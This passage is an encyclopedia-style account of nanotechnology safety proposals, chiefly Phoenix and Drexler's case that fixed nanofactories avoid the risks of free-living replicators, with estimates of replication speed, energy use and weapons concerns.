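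The central computer and its program can be as large and well protected as the designers like, and people can inspect the program without opening any of the machines. But a mistake in the broadcast reaches every machine at once, so designers need strong checks at the source. Phoenix adds that early assemblers of this kind would have little or no ability to detect and correct their own errors. Anyone able to redesign the machine could give it enough memory to hold the full program.

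### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A nanofactory's fabricators would be fixed in place, take in prepared chemicals and receive instructions from a computer. They would have no means of moving around or feeding on natural materials. The machinery could still make more machinery, but only when someone supplied what it needed and directed it to do so.

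In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complained that a misreading of the original had created a public misconception about replicators. He blamed it for making molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade.

Phoenix and Drexler's proposal is the strongest safeguard of those described here because it doesn't rely on a part that must work in every machine. A replicator with a counter becomes dangerous if the counter breaks. A fabricator fixed in a factory would need many new abilities at once to operate outside it, and random damage is extremely unlikely to provide them all.

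A nanofactory could nevertheless multiply quickly with people's help. Phoenix estimated that one could make a duplicate in as little as fifteen hours. Each kilogram made would take up to 250 kilowatt-hours, so a large power station could supply enough energy to make about 12,000 small nanofactories a day. The need for power, cooling and purified chemicals would make uncontrolled growth easy to notice and interrupt, at least while the factories were few and their owners cooperated.

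Phoenix and Drexler accept that somebody could deliberately build a free-living replicator, though they expect this to be very difficult and see little incentive for it. They want governments to prohibit such machines. They consider ordinary weapons the greater danger, because nanofactories could make weapons more easily than replicators and more people would pay for them. Redundancy and error correction would not prevent a nanofactory from making weapons, since it would be working as its owner intended.
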